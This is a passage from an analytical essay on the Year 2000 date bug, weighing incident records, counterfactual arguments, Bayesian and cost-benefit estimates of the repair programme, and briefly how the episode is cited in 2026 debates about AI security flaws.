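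About 4,000 women at nine hospitals had the screening test for Down's syndrome while the fault was active, and 150 received incorrect results. The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* gives 154. The hospital told these women, most of whom were over 35, that they were at low risk when they were at high risk. Four gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had late abortions. A woman told that she was at high risk could go on to have amniocentesis, a diagnostic test. The women given incorrect results lost the chance to have that test and make a decision at the normal time, though nobody can say how many of the four would have decided differently.

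About one result in 27 was wrong. Staff noticed something odd but put it down to "a different mixture of women coming through", and the report blamed overconfidence based on the service's past success. According to The Independent, a routine audit found the fault after 20 weeks, while Thomas credits a health visitor who noticed an unusual number of births. The American and international centres had already closed by the time the fault was found.

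Users complain about a dead terminal within minutes, but a wrong risk estimate looks just like a right one, so a monitoring centre was unlikely to catch this kind of failure at any time.

### Missing reports and doubtful ones

The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Germany and Norway, had reported no incidents on the international centre's website, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. In Britain, card terminals had failed and surveys had found computer failures at about 5% of private firms.

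The committee thought companies and countries had no incentive to report problems. Senator Bennett also blamed embarrassment, and the Deseret News reported that he told the Senate the committee knew of problems abroad that people had later denied. The international centre agreed that many more glitches had probably occurred than became public, but thought this was because staff had quickly fixed or patched them. All three explanations are plausible and fit the surveys before the rollover, in which over 70% of companies had already had glitches that the public almost never heard about.

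Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have missed, and it can also be used on lists of failures. If officials list n₁ failures, newspapers list n₂, and m failures are on both lists, the total is roughly

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

In an invented example, officials record 40 failures, newspapers report 60, and 12 appear on both lists, so officials found 20% of the newspapers' cases. If they also found 20% of all cases, their 40 records would put the total at about 200. But both lists probably favoured dramatic failures, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The method fails for the 32 countries because their lists had no overlap, so the formula divides by zero.

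The lists also contain doubtful and duplicate entries. The Senate committee could not verify each incident or confirm that the date bug had caused it. Its appendix includes a 30-minute power cut in Carson City, Nevada, and railway gates that failed "without reason". Power cuts also happen on ordinary days, and people were looking for them in the first week of 2000. The appendix lists the Republic of Korea and South Korea separately, and the same loss of heating in an apartment building seems to appear under both. It also lists faults in unemployment benefit systems in Florida and Kentucky twice.

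Failures of replacement systems are harder to classify. Thomas writes that many companies replaced old software in a hurry, cut the testing short, and rarely connected later failures with the date bug. He describes an Australian utility that could no longer issue accurate bills or collect direct debits, ran out of money and needed a rescue by the state government. That failure belongs in a count of all the harm from the episode, but not in an estimate of what the bug would have done if left unrepaired. A good record would have had a column for the cause, with at least "unrepaired fault", "faulty repair or replacement" and "unknown".

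### Which claims the record supports

The claim that there was no major disruption is well supported, because emergency managers in all 50 American states were on duty and in contact with the federal government, and reporters had gathered to watch for trouble. It covers only failures that people could see. A few entries in the committee's appendix still need checking, especially the "cascading failures" in Pakistani transmission lines around four places, including Multan and Faisalabad. If the date bug caused these failures and they lasted for days, the claim would need an exception, but the entry doesn't include their duration.

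The record is not enough for a total count of failures. The committee referred to "hundreds" of problems, which is at best a minimum. One line of its appendix covers malfunctions at more than 15% of France's small businesses, which would be more than 150,000 firms in a country with a million small businesses. The appendix gives the same space to one sports centre in Sweden whose computerised entry system stopped working.

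Surveys are more useful than lists for testing forecasts because they give a share of companies. Gartner had predicted that 15% of British companies would have a mission-critical failure, but the British surveys found that only about 5% had computer failures of any kind. For Gartner to have been right, all of those failures would have had to be critical, and another 10% of companies would have had to have critical failures later. Gartner had predicted 33% for France, where a little over 15% of small businesses had malfunctions. Although the committee doesn't describe how the surveys were done, the British result is fairly strong evidence against Gartner's prediction. The French result is weaker evidence.

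Lists of failures are an unreliable way to compare countries. The committee's appendix has 24 entries for Japan and three for Germany, but Japanese companies and agencies may have reported more of what went wrong. A supplier's certification was also a poor guide to what would fail. According to Nextgov's *Y2K global glitch list complete* (2000), a heart monitor at a Sri Lankan hospital reset its date to 1994 at the rollover, although the manufacturer had certified it as ready.

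## Working out what would have happened without the repairs

No country is known to have suffered a national breakdown in January 2000, but people still disagree about why. The new year would have been calm whether repairs had removed a serious danger or the danger had always been small. Choosing between these explanations requires an estimate of what would have happened without the repairs.

People who argued about what would have happened without the repairs often had different scenarios in mind. In an interview published as the US Department of State's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), Koskinen imagined that everyone had stopped work two years before the deadline. He thought the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January, banks would have struggled to calculate what they owed, and payrolls would have failed. He also expected that telephones and some power systems would then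 have gradually deteriorated. Quiggin imagined that owners had repaired only the few systems that had to run continuously and left the rest until they failed.

Both men could be right, because Quiggin's alternative includes repairing many of the systems Koskinen worried about most. Koskinen also accepted that many smaller organisations had made quick fixes at the end and come through well. They disagree mainly about how many systems needed attention before 1 January 2000.

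### Faults that repair teams found

The best evidence that repairs prevented serious harm comes from faults that people found in time. Thomas lists several. Britain's Ministry of Defence admitted that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would have failed to respond to an attack because of a fault in the equipment that activated the missile. In mid-1998 a Swedish utility set a reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, expecting them to run normally, and the computers shut the reactor down. The US Coast Guard found faults that would have made ships lose steering control.

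These cases vary in reliability. The ministry had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing weakness. But Thomas took the Swedish and Coast Guard cases from a website that collected such reports. His own consultants told him about another error, which they had found on BP's oil platforms. He says it would have caused "significant disruption" but does not explain what it would have done.

A software engineer who commented on Quiggin's later essay about the bug had found faults that would have affected a company testing samples for millions of patients in Queensland. Samples spoil and some tests are urgent, so even a short failure would have left a backlog that staff had to clear quickly.

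According to Koskinen, Los Angeles County checked thousands of systems and estimated that about 60% of its "intelligent systems" would have stopped, leaving it unable to pay staff or benefits. The county had just finished a large repair programme, so it had some reason to give a high figure. Even if the true share was only 6%, a county with 2,000 such systems would have had 120 stop at about the same time.

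Neumann wrote in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that serious social disruption could have occurred if press coverage had not spurred so much progress in the last six months, but he gave no probability. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged the level of effort justified because testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that the risks of inaction were too great. This suggests the effort was sensible at the time, but it is much weaker evidence about what would have happened without it, since some of that early research greatly overstated the failure rate of embedded chips.

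### Places that did little and had little trouble

Quiggin's best evidence comes from places that made less effort. Italy's official year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Quiggin says much of Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the bug. In November 1999 the British body Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. The predicted chaos did not come. Schools and small businesses that had done little also had few problems when they reopened.

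In eWeek's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K* (2005), the columnist Seltzer asked why serious problems had not appeared in poor countries that had made few repairs, if repairs were what had prevented them elsewhere. He concluded that the faults must have been either rarer or less harmful than experts had claimed.

Another possibility is that the faults were serious but forecasters underestimated the people fixing them. Glass, who wrote a column for working programmers, argued in *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice* (Communications of the ACM) that even well-informed experts had been too gloomy. Clients call in consultants when projects are in trouble, so consultants see mostly failing projects and come to doubt that anyone can finish one. Glass thought the problem was real and the repairs worthwhile, but still blamed those who had predicted disaster. Thomas, who defends the repairs,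 concedes that some people exaggerated the threat and that systems depended on each other less tightly than he and others had feared.

### Was Italy really a country without repairs?

Umpleby called the date change a large-scale social experiment because societies around the world faced the same threat at the same time. Researchers call a comparison between well-prepared and little-prepared places a natural experiment, because circumstances rather than a scientist decided which places made repairs. The comparison works only if the little-prepared places really went without repairs, used similar systems, and could not hide their failures, and each of these conditions is doubtful.

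Many of these places had done more than outsiders knew. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) draws on a conference of year 2000 managers held in late January 2000. Italy appointed a national coordinator in late 1998, but he had no office, staff or budget for several months. When he checked with the main utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Nobody had told the government about this work, which multinational companies had apparently been doing with the utilities because their own offices and factories in Italy depended on them.

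Other outsiders found this hard to believe. In December 1999 Kazim Isfahani, an analyst at Giga Information Group, told Computerworld that it was "ridiculous" to think Italy and Spain were suddenly ready when the United States had needed five or six years. The Senate committee later concluded that people had underestimated how many repairs took place in the last two months of the year.

Quiggin replies that Italy confined its work to critical systems, and that most advocates of a serious effort thought even this work was inadequate. However, those advocates may have based their judgment on what the government knew. Spending figures are more informative. Thomas quotes estimates that Italy spent $2.5 billion on the bug in 1999, about $97 per telephone line, compared with about $195 in the United States. Telephone lines are a crude measure of how many computers a country has, and the figures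 leave out earlier years, when American organisations were already hard at work. Still, Italy did make repairs, though fewer than the United States.

Clock rollbacks also make the comparison unreliable. The Senate committee wrote that most fixes outside the United States were temporary rollbacks, and its list of incidents includes one on Iraq's oil export pipeline. A machine with its clock set back to 1972 does not reach the date that would make it fail, so the fact that it kept working is not evidence that the fault was harmless. Quiggin does not discuss rollbacks in his 2005 article, but he could fairly say that if such a quick fix was enough, many owners did not need years of expensive work.

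### Did other people's repairs protect everyone?

Oren, writing in The Conversation, argues that suppliers sent software patches all over the world, so the efforts of people who prepared protected those who did not. This might have involved few suppliers, since Umpleby says that only six to eight companies made the control systems that balance loads in power grids, water networks and gas pipelines. Shell ran training seminars abroad and shared information about vulnerable systems. Koskinen said that engineers took about a year to establish that lifts were not at risk, and that countries that started late could then ignore them.

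Quiggin replies that this kind of "piggybacking" does not fit the official account, in which owners had to check huge numbers of individual devices. He also asks why, if it worked for Italy, Australia did not do the same.

His reply about checking is strong for software that an organisation wrote itself, since no American patch could have repaired an Italian bank's own payroll program. It is weaker for standard products, because once one engineer finds that a particular controller fails, every other owner of that model can look up the result. His question about Australia is fair for a small country, but not every country can wait for others to do the testing.

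Patches also protected only people who installed them. According to the Senate committee's list, the systems controlling lifts and air conditioning in some Kazakh government buildings failed because nobody had installed the supplier's upgrades. A small trucking firm in Portland skipped an upgrade and could not open its accounts. These cases show what unrepaired products did when the date arrived. Neither caused a disaster, but two cases cannot show what would have happened if no supplier had issued any patches.

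### Analogue equipment, hand controls and missing reports

Koskinen explained the calm in developing countries mainly by their lack of digital equipment. Many of their power and telephone systems were analogue, with gauges instead of digital readouts. Before the rollover, E-Commerce Times had already reported that the International Y2K Cooperation Center gave limited digital control as a reason to expect only moderate effects.

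Quiggin accepts that this might be true of very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were widespread. He adds that less advanced countries should have fared worse because they had older systems, and the bug was most common in mainframe programs from the 1970s and 1980s. He is right about Italy, but his point about older systems assumes that poorer countries had old computers. A power station run with gauges had no old software that could fail. The most exposed countries were probably those rich enough to computerise early but slow to replace their systems. The absence of major failures in Italy is therefore better evidence for Quiggin than the same result in twenty countries with few computers.

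Many operators also kept services running by hand. Umpleby reports that the automatic systems in Russian and Ukrainian fossil-fuel power plants had date problems, so staff ran the plants manually. Grenada's customs service worked without its faulty computer system. One report put electricity consumption on New Year's Eve at a third of normal, partly because owners had shut down so much equipment. Some power equipment failed, but there was plenty of spare supply elsewhere.

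Quiggin can cite this in support of fix on failure. If workers can run a power station by hand, a date fault in its automatic controls need not cause a disaster. But these workers were ready because of years of warnings about the date. Without those warnings, fewer staff would have been at work on the last Friday night of the year, and more equipment would have been running.

Some failures went unreported. Quiggin overstated the case when he wrote that European countries were "evidently unaffected by computer failure". The Senate committee's list for Italy includes failed systems at courthouses in Naples and Venice, a court in Bari that accidentally erased its 1999 data, and problems in 20 small town governments. Together with the malfunctions at French small businesses, these faults cast some doubt on Quiggin's claim that unprepared organisations had "few, if any, problems". They add little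 support to the view that repairs averted a catastrophe, since nobody could have hidden a national power cut.

Comparing less-prepared schools and small businesses in English-speaking countries with their better-prepared neighbours avoids some of these difficulties, because both groups used the same telephones and electricity. But the less-prepared ones also depended on banks and utilities that other people had repaired, and owners who did nothing may have been the ones with the least to lose. Their experience is good evidence about small offices but hardly any about banks.

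### The effect of a quiet New Year on the odds

Bayes' rule can combine these points. In the example below, "serious danger" means an advanced country with no repairs would have lost essential services for days. "Mild danger" means it would have had scattered faults that owners could fix. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

Suppose someone starts by thinking the two are equally likely. If the chance of calm is *a* under serious danger and *b* under mild danger, then after seeing calm,

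P(serious danger) = a / (a + b)

In a well-repaired country, calm might be 90% likely whether or not the danger was serious, because good repairs remove even a serious danger. Starting from even odds, the probability that the danger was serious is still 0.9 / 1.8, or 50%, so the calm has not changed the odds. Repairs can fail, so calm may have been slightly less likely if the danger was serious, but the effect would be small.

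In a country that made few repairs, a quiet New Year might be 20% likely if the danger was serious and 90% likely if it was mild. If serious and mild danger seemed equally likely beforehand, a quiet New Year lowers the probability of serious danger from 50% to 0.2 / 1.1, or about 18%. This is why Quiggin was right to look at Italy, and why a quiet New Year in the United States could not settle the question.

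However, the 20% figure holds only if nothing protected the little-repaired country. If patches, multinationals or late repairs protected it, calm would have been 90% likely there too. The table shows how much this possibility reduces the effect.

| Chance that others' work or late repairs protected the country | Chance of calm under serious danger | Probability of serious danger after a calm New Year |
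|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 18% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 29% |
| 50% | 55% | 38% |
| 75% | 72.5% | 45% |
| 100% | 90% | 50% |

Umpleby's account of the Italian utilities suggests that electricity in Italy had at least a 50% chance of protection. The chance would be much lower for a small Italian firm with its own accounting program.

Adding more quiet countries helps less than it seems to, because they all used products from the same suppliers. If ten little-repaired countries were independent and had no protection, the probability of serious danger would fall to less than one in three million. But if there is a 50% chance that the shared suppliers protected all ten, the probability never falls below about 33%, however many quiet countries are added. Correlation also made the original danger hard to estimate.

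The faults found during repair, however, are evidence of serious danger. If the faults that Thomas lists were twice as likely to turn up under serious danger as under mild danger, the 38% probability of serious danger in the table would rise to 55%. Two people could therefore agree about every event and still be on opposite sides of 50%, because one thinks the suppliers' patches mattered more or finds the test failures more alarming.

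### A verdict for each kind of system

A single probability for "serious danger" also hides large differences between systems. The confidence figures below are judgements based on the evidence above and the tests described earlier, and nobody could calculate them exactly.

| Kind of system | Likely result if owners had repaired it only after it failed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Old accounting software in large organisations | Many payrolls, benefits and bills wrong or late, for days or weeks | 90% |
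| Embedded devices that work on their own | Mostly wrong dates, with a few dangerous failures | 95% |
| Small offices | Short interruptions, with staff working on paper or resetting clocks | 95% |
| Central control systems | Some plants and networks stopped | 85% |
| Central control systems | No power cut across much of a country for more than 48 hours | 75% |

The case for repair is clearest for old accounting software, which had to calculate with dates and couldn't be fixed by an outside supplier. Even Quiggin agrees that repairing mission-critical systems in large organisations was a success. It is unclear how quickly owners could have fixed these programs after they failed. Another commenter on his essay, who had worked on a repair project, thought that Australia's welfare payments would have broken down but that staff would probably have restored them within hours or days. Koskinen points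 out that American federal agencies had a coordinated programme from 1995 and were still repairing systems in mid-1999. But they were trying to fix everything in advance, whereas after a failure they could have started with the programs that had stopped.

But companies everywhere would have needed the same programmers in the same week, which is why "weeks" is in the table. It is much less certain whether all these late payments would have caused a recession, and a one-in-three chance is perhaps a reasonable guess.

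The conclusion about embedded devices relies on tests in 1999, in which most devices either ignored the year or used it only for records. Koskinen concluded that the chips themselves generally "turned out not to care what date it was". The remaining worry is that a popular model, such as an infusion pump used in hundreds of hospitals, might have had a dangerous fault.

Small offices faced little risk from their personal computers, most of which needed only a new date. Thomas explains that many machines would start up in 2000 with the date set to 1 April 1980 and would work properly once someone corrected it. One version of the built-in start-up program from 1994–95 kept returning the date to 1994, so the owner had to replace the program or buy another computer. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Declares Y2K Rollover a Success* (2000) quotes Koskinen as saying that most of the businesses still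 at risk had five or fewer employees. A firm of that size can usually write its invoices by hand for a week. The Cambridge survey and the uneventful early dates of 1999 also support the view that small offices faced little risk.

Central control systems are the hardest case. Koskinen gives the example of airport runway lights. The lights did not need the date, but they fed information to a system that switched them on and off in a cycle, and that system did need it. The reactor in Sweden is a similar case if Thomas's source is right. So few companies made the largest control systems that one faulty product could have stopped plants in several countries on the same night. Having so few makers also made repair easier, because one company's fix could reach all those plants.

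On the other hand, American utilities found date problems in fewer than 3% of their mission-critical components, and operators ran the Russian and Ukrainian plants by hand. Joe Weiss, of the American power industry's research institute, was asked at the January conference why he had not told the public that the grid would work. He said his colleagues had thought it would, and had done everything they could think of, but "might have missed something". If people with this much information were unsure about a grid they had already repaired, nobody should be more than about 75% confident about an unrepaired one.

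### Records that would have settled the argument

The people who did the repairs had most of the missing evidence but did not collect it in a useful form. They knew which programs had faults, and often what happened when they set the clock forward. For each fault, a good record would have included:

- what the system did when its clock passed midnight, before anyone changed the program
- who would have been affected, and whether they could have worked around it
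- how long a programmer took to fix it
- how many other organisations used the same product

With a list of the faults, an analyst could have ranked them by their consequences and added up the harm. A count alone is not enough, because ten thousand misprinted dates matter less than one payment system that stops for a week.

Researchers could have estimated how many critical systems would have failed without repairs by testing a random sample. If they had copied the unrepaired versions of 500 systems, moved the clocks forward and seen 30 stop, the estimated failure rate would have been 6%, with a 95% range of about 4% to 8%. Companies that had kept their old programs could have run this test after 2000. Luis Villa, in a comment on Crooked Timber's *The misallocation of scepticism* (2006), doubted that a proper general assessment was possible, because every owner of old software had to check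 its own code and there was no single program for experts to examine. He was right that checking one company's program could not show whether another's was safe, but estimating the overall failure rate did not require checking every program.

Umpleby's paper comes closest to ranking the failures by severity. Umpleby reports that 80% of the failures that occurred were insignificant, 16% caused brief interruptions and 4% caused significant ones, but does not say how many failures there were or how anyone judged their severity. Teams had repaired the most important systems first, so the remaining faults were probably milder than the ones they had removed. Applying the 4% to the thousands of faults found before 2000 would probably underestimate how many were serious.

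Quiggin found no serious attempt to do better. Australia's official account of its programme was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. He thinks officials had little to gain from such a comparison, because they could always credit the absence of trouble to their own work. Sceptics had a reason to ask for the data, but the fault logs belonged to the organisations that had paid for the repairs.

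## Deciding how much repair was worth paying for

Without those logs, nobody can say exactly what the repairs prevented. We can still ask whether they were worth the money given what people knew at the time, which is a separate question from whether the forecasts were right. Yardeni's 70% chance of recession scored badly, but anyone who believed it had good reason to pay for repairs. A company could also correctly expect only mild trouble and still spend far too much preventing it.

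Keith Rankin, a New Zealand columnist, compared the repairs to insurance in *Y2K: the Benefits exceeded the Costs* (2000). He thought that by December 1999 the chance of a major strike by the bug was at most 1 in 20, so a quiet New Year should have surprised nobody. But that was the risk left after the repairs, and to judge the spending we need to know how much larger the risk would have been without it.

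### What people spent

Brown and Campbell (1999), in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a study for the US Commerce Department, put American spending at about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001. They were confident that it would reach at least $50 billion and thought it unlikely to pass $150 billion. The federal government's share was about $8.5 billion. One of their sources was IDC, a market research firm, which gave a figure for each year:

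| | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US spending ($ billion) | 4.6 | 15.5 | 27.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 114 |

Federal Reserve analysts, working partly from company reports to investors, estimated spending on the Year 2000 problem at $65 billion for 1998 to 2000. IDC's figures for those years add up to $66 billion. The match is partly luck, because the analysts thought their method might understate business spending, and IDC left out legal fees and chips in non-computer equipment.

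Other estimates were higher. The final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem quotes Gartner's range of $150 billion to $225 billion for the United States, and an IDC estimate of $320 billion for the world. It attributes the world figure of $500 billion to a journalist at Newsweek. Australia's official estimate was A$12 billion, which Quiggin suspected was too high. The Australian federal government had repaired its systems more thoroughly than most other organisations, and its whole programme cost only A$544 million.

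All these figures depend on what counts as a repair. A company that replaced its payroll system in 1998 could attribute all or none of the cost to the date bug. Young adds that many companies kept their accounts by department and could not add up the cost of a project that involved all of them.

### A break-even calculation

The commerce secretary, William Daley, defended the $100 billion by saying that "the potential cost of not doing anything was far greater", according to Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999). But a potential cost has to be multiplied by its probability before anyone can compare it with a bill. If repairs cost C and reduce the probability of a loss L by Δp, they pay for themselves when

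Δp × L > C, or Δp > C / L

The slump that Yardeni feared would have cut American output by 5%. Good News' *Y2K-bug U.S. repair bill* gives annual output as $9 trillion, so the loss would have been $450 billion. To be worth paying for, $100 billion of repairs had to cut the probability of a slump by at least 22 percentage points. Later revisions put 1999 output nearer $9.6 trillion, which lowers the threshold to 21 points.

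| Feared loss | Size of loss | Net cost of repairs | Cut in probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slump of 5% | $450 billion | $100 billion | 22 points |
| Slump, low estimate of spending | $450 billion | $50 billion | 11 points |
| Slump, high estimate of spending | $450 billion | $150 billion | 33 points |
| Slump, counting the growth it prevented | $990 billion | $100 billion | 10 points |
| Slump, with some spending only brought forward | $450 billion | $68 billion | 15 points |
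| Breakdown costing 30% of a year's output | $2.7 trillion | $100 billion | 4 points |
| Breakdown, with some spending only brought forward | $2.7 trillion | $68 billion | 3 points |

The fourth row compares the slump with an economy that kept growing 3% a year. If output fell 5% in a year and took another year to recover, the country would have lost about 11% of a year's output by then.

The repairs had to cut the chance of a recession by 22 percentage points to pay for themselves. If that chance was one in three without advance repairs and 6% with them, the cut was 27 points, which was just enough. If it was one in five without them, the cut was 14 points, which was not enough unless we count lost growth. Reasonable people could therefore disagree, on this simplest calculation, about whether the whole programme was worth its cost.

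The spending is much easier to justify in the breakdown rows, which is a reason to distrust them. If the feared loss were a whole year's output, repairs would be worth their cost if they cut its probability by about one percentage point. Nobody had evidence that could tell a 1% risk of such a disaster from a 0.1% risk, so an advocate who was free to choose the size of the disaster could justify almost any budget.

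The sum also treats the $100 billion as a single purchase, but owners could have spent only part of it. Suppose that $40 billion spent on the most important systems cut the chance of a slump by 20 percentage points, and the other $60 billion cut it by 5 more. The first part would have prevented $90 billion of expected loss and the second only $22.5 billion. The whole programme would still have paid for itself, even though most of the money was badly spent. These figures are invented, but they show that the Senate committee could be right that the effort was justified and Quiggin could also be right that most of the spending was wasted.

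### What else the money bought

The Senate committee counted other benefits. During the repairs, many organisations discovered that their computer inventories were inaccurate or missing. Some documented old systems for the first time, and the US Postal Service completely renovated its information systems. Young also lists better testing and planning for emergencies. Rankin argued that private firms would never have audited the world's software without a deadline, though he called the return on that audit "unmeasurable".

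The easiest benefit to value is replacement that would have happened anyway. Suppose $40 billion of the $100 billion went on new systems that owners would otherwise have bought three years later. At 8% interest, paying $40 billion three years early costs about $8 billion, so the programme's cost falls to $68 billion, as in the table. This somewhat understates the cost, because computers were improving quickly and buyers who waited would have got better ones.

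The committee also pointed out that much of the money came from existing computer budgets and that productivity kept rising. But spending from an existing budget still takes money from other projects. Brown and Campbell thought that, with the economy at nearly full employment, the repairs had displaced consumption and more productive investment.

A much larger claim comes from the stock market. Anderson, Banker and Ravindran, in *The new productivity paradox*, found that in March 1999 each dollar a large American company spent on the date bug was associated with about $60 of extra market value. They report that many companies took the occasion to replace a cluster of old systems with one integrated package. *Value Implications of Investments in Information Technology* suggests that the upgrades also prepared companies for online business. Both explanations are plausible, but the spending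 can't have caused all of the extra value. Brown and Campbell put the Fortune 500's spending at more than $35 billion. At $60 for each dollar, that would have created over $2 trillion of market value, nearly a quarter of a year's national output. Companies with good prospects probably also spent more on their computers.

### When it was cheaper to wait for a failure

Fix on failure, which meant repairing a system only after it broke, was attractive because the repair itself was usually cheap. Brown and Campbell say that finding the fault and testing the repair cost the most, and Young puts testing alone at 50% to 80% of a project. Owners who waited avoided most of the search, since a system that has stopped is easy to find. One survey found that about 10% of businesses were taking this approach with equipment containing embedded chips.

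Suppose it costs R to check and repair a system in advance. If the owner waits, there is a probability p that it fails. The repair then costs F, and the owner loses D for each of the d days the system is out of action. Waiting is cheaper when

p × (F + d × D) < R

A shop might have a stock program that would cost $10,000 to check and repair in advance. Without that work, the program has a 20% chance of failing. If it fails, the repair would cost $5,000, and each day without the program would cost another $2,000. If an engineer can come the same day, the expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × $7,000, or $1,400, so the shop should wait.

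Now suppose 500 customers of the same repair firm fail on the same morning, and its ten engineers can each fix one system a day. The last customer waits 50 working days and the average customer about 25. The expected cost of waiting rises to 0.2 × $55,000, or $11,000, and the shop should have repaired the program in advance. Each owner who decides to wait also lengthens the queue for everyone else, which a sensible owner has no reason to consider. Brown and Campbell gave this as one reason for governments to draw public attention to the bug.

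Waiting for a failure was also unacceptable where a system continuously controlled something dangerous, or where nobody could undo the damage. Quiggin's exception for continuously running systems, such as aircraft navigation, covers many of these cases, but he said less about failures that nobody notices. The Sheffield laboratory did in effect fix its screening software on failure, but it took about 20 weeks to discover the failure.

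Some owners could stop operating over the date change, which was cheaper than either repairing or waiting. Brown and Campbell cite press reports that Air Vietnam, which flew old aircraft that nobody had certified, decided not to fly on 31 December and 1 January. The airline lost two days' earnings, as did some hotels and taxi drivers that relied on its passengers.

### How the answer changed between 1997 and 1999

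Starting repairs late could be reasonable. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (1999), in *Y2K*, modelled an economy in which everyone knows that output will fall on a fixed date and can spend money beforehand to reduce the fall. Repairs earn nothing until that date, while the same money invested in ordinary equipment earns a return immediately. The best plan is therefore to wait, then begin repairs and increase them steadily up to the deadline. Spending in IDC's figures follows this pattern until 1998 but falls slightly in 1999, perhaps because owners needed time for testing and did not want to change systems that had already passed.

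Everyone in the model knows how large the loss will be, so the model leaves out another reason to wait, the chance that evidence will arrive. The table uses IDC's figures and the $450 billion slump to show what was still at stake on four dates. It counts only repairs not yet paid for, because no decision could recover money already spent. It also assumes that spending was spread evenly through 1999.

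| Date | Repairs still to pay for before 2000 | Cut in probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | $88 billion | 20 points |
| January 1998 | $61 billion | 14 points |
| January 1999 | $29 billion | 6 points |
| July 1999 | $14 billion | 3 points |

In January 1997 there were almost no test results. To justify paying for further repairs, a planner who thought the risk of a slump was 30% without them had to believe that they would cut that risk by two thirds. That belief was optimistic but not absurd, and the planner could start with the most important systems and decide about the rest later.

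By July 1999 the remaining repairs had to achieve much less to be worth paying for, but there was also less risk to remove. If critical failures were independent, a forecaster who put the risk at 30% in January could have lowered it to 3% by July, and the repairs would have had to remove all of it. If failures came in batches, the estimate might still have been 21%, and removing about 15% of that risk would have been enough. The case for finishing the work therefore depended on how closely failures were correlated, which nobody had measured. It was strongest for central control systems and old accounting programs, and weak for small offices.

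These dates also limit what Quiggin's evidence from 1999 can prove. Stopping all American work on 1 July 1999 would have saved about an eighth of the total bill, and stopping in January would have saved a quarter. The share would be larger in countries that started later. To show that most of the American money was wasted, he has to rely on arguments that were available in 1997. Some of these are good, such as his point that engineers design critical equipment to fail safely, so that level-crossing barriers drop if the power goes off. But after the aluminium plant's shutdown in 1996, a planner could not assume that engineers had always designed equipment this way.

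### Why institutions might overspend

Quiggin thought consultants had taken advantage of an existing fear rather than lobbied their way to the money. He thought the main cause of the spending was how organisations assign blame. A manager who recommended fix on failure would get little credit for saving money and a great deal of blame if something broke, while one who recommended repairing everything ran little risk either way. Young, who managed repair projects, described the work as "all guts, no glory if we succeeded, and all blame had we failed".

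Lawsuits made this worse. Quiggin thought juries had little sympathy for organisations that knowingly ignored a small risk, and any juror could understand the risk from the Year 2000 bug. Young says some boards took the bug seriously only when directors learned that they could be personally liable. A sceptic would also bear all the consequences of being wrong, while the benefits of being right went mostly to other people. In an earlier version of his paper, Quiggin noted that even after experts stopped expecting most failures to come at midnight, nobody reconsidered the option of fixing systems only after they failed.

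A National Academies study of the US Air Force gives direct evidence of this kind of waste. It quotes a staff member who several times spent two or three days answering questions from the Pentagon about systems in the lowest priority category, although local staff had wanted to concentrate on the important ones.

The theory fits some organisations better than others. Young lists companies that put off repairs because the work brought in no revenue, and he would bet that more than half started at least a year late. Fear of blame evidently had little effect on them before about 1998. Brown and Campbell point out that a firm with many competitors can't pass the cost of unnecessary repairs on to its customers, but a government agency or a regulated monopoly often can. Overspending was therefore most likely in public bodies and utilities.

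Quiggin also used lawsuits to explain why only English-speaking countries made a large official effort. But the Senate committee reports that some analysts thought Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States. Neither country has the English tradition of suing for damages, so lawsuits cannot be the whole explanation.

Quiggin proposed relying less on lawsuits to allocate blame, appointing an official sceptic, and evaluating large programmes after they end. He admitted that reforms of liability law had achieved little. He modelled the sceptic on the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate", who collected evidence against candidates for sainthood. Pope John Paul II abolished the post in 1983 and went on to create more saints than all his predecessors since the sixteenth century combined. Quiggin took this as a sign that the advocate had been an obstacle, but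 it does not show whether the advocate had blocked the right candidates. A sceptic in 1997 would have been most useful for insisting that agencies test a sample of their systems before paying to repair the rest.

Quiggin doubted that his remedies would have prevented the overspending, though they might have reduced it and moved some of the money into general disaster preparation. Evaluation afterwards is the cheapest remedy and the hardest for officials to oppose, but for the date bug it would have required records that repair teams did not keep.

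## Checking how far AI failures resemble the date bug

Quiggin found no serious evaluation of the date-bug repairs, and without one, people can remember the episode in whatever way suits their argument. In debates about AI, some cite it as proof that warnings lead to repairs, and others as proof that experts exaggerate. A third group thinks the date bug was too simple to be any guide to AI.

### What people use the comparison to argue

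In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found and exploited security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Two writers soon compared the rush to fix such flaws with the late 1990s. Mogull (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos is Here*, wrote on 8 April for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. He thought organisations had beaten the date bug because they had national resources and a hard deadline. Security flaws have no such deadline, because attackers can use them on any day. Dash (2026), in *Y2K 2.0*, published two days later, also credits the repairs for beating the date bug, but he wrote that this time nobody knows which systems have the fault or "what date the new millennium starts".

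A cybersecurity director at the consultancy CGI argued in TechRadar's *AI and the ghosts of tech booms past* (7 September 2026) that a threat people successfully dealt with can later seem exaggerated. But people can also wrongly credit their precautions when the threat was exaggerated, and his firm sells services for dealing with such threats.

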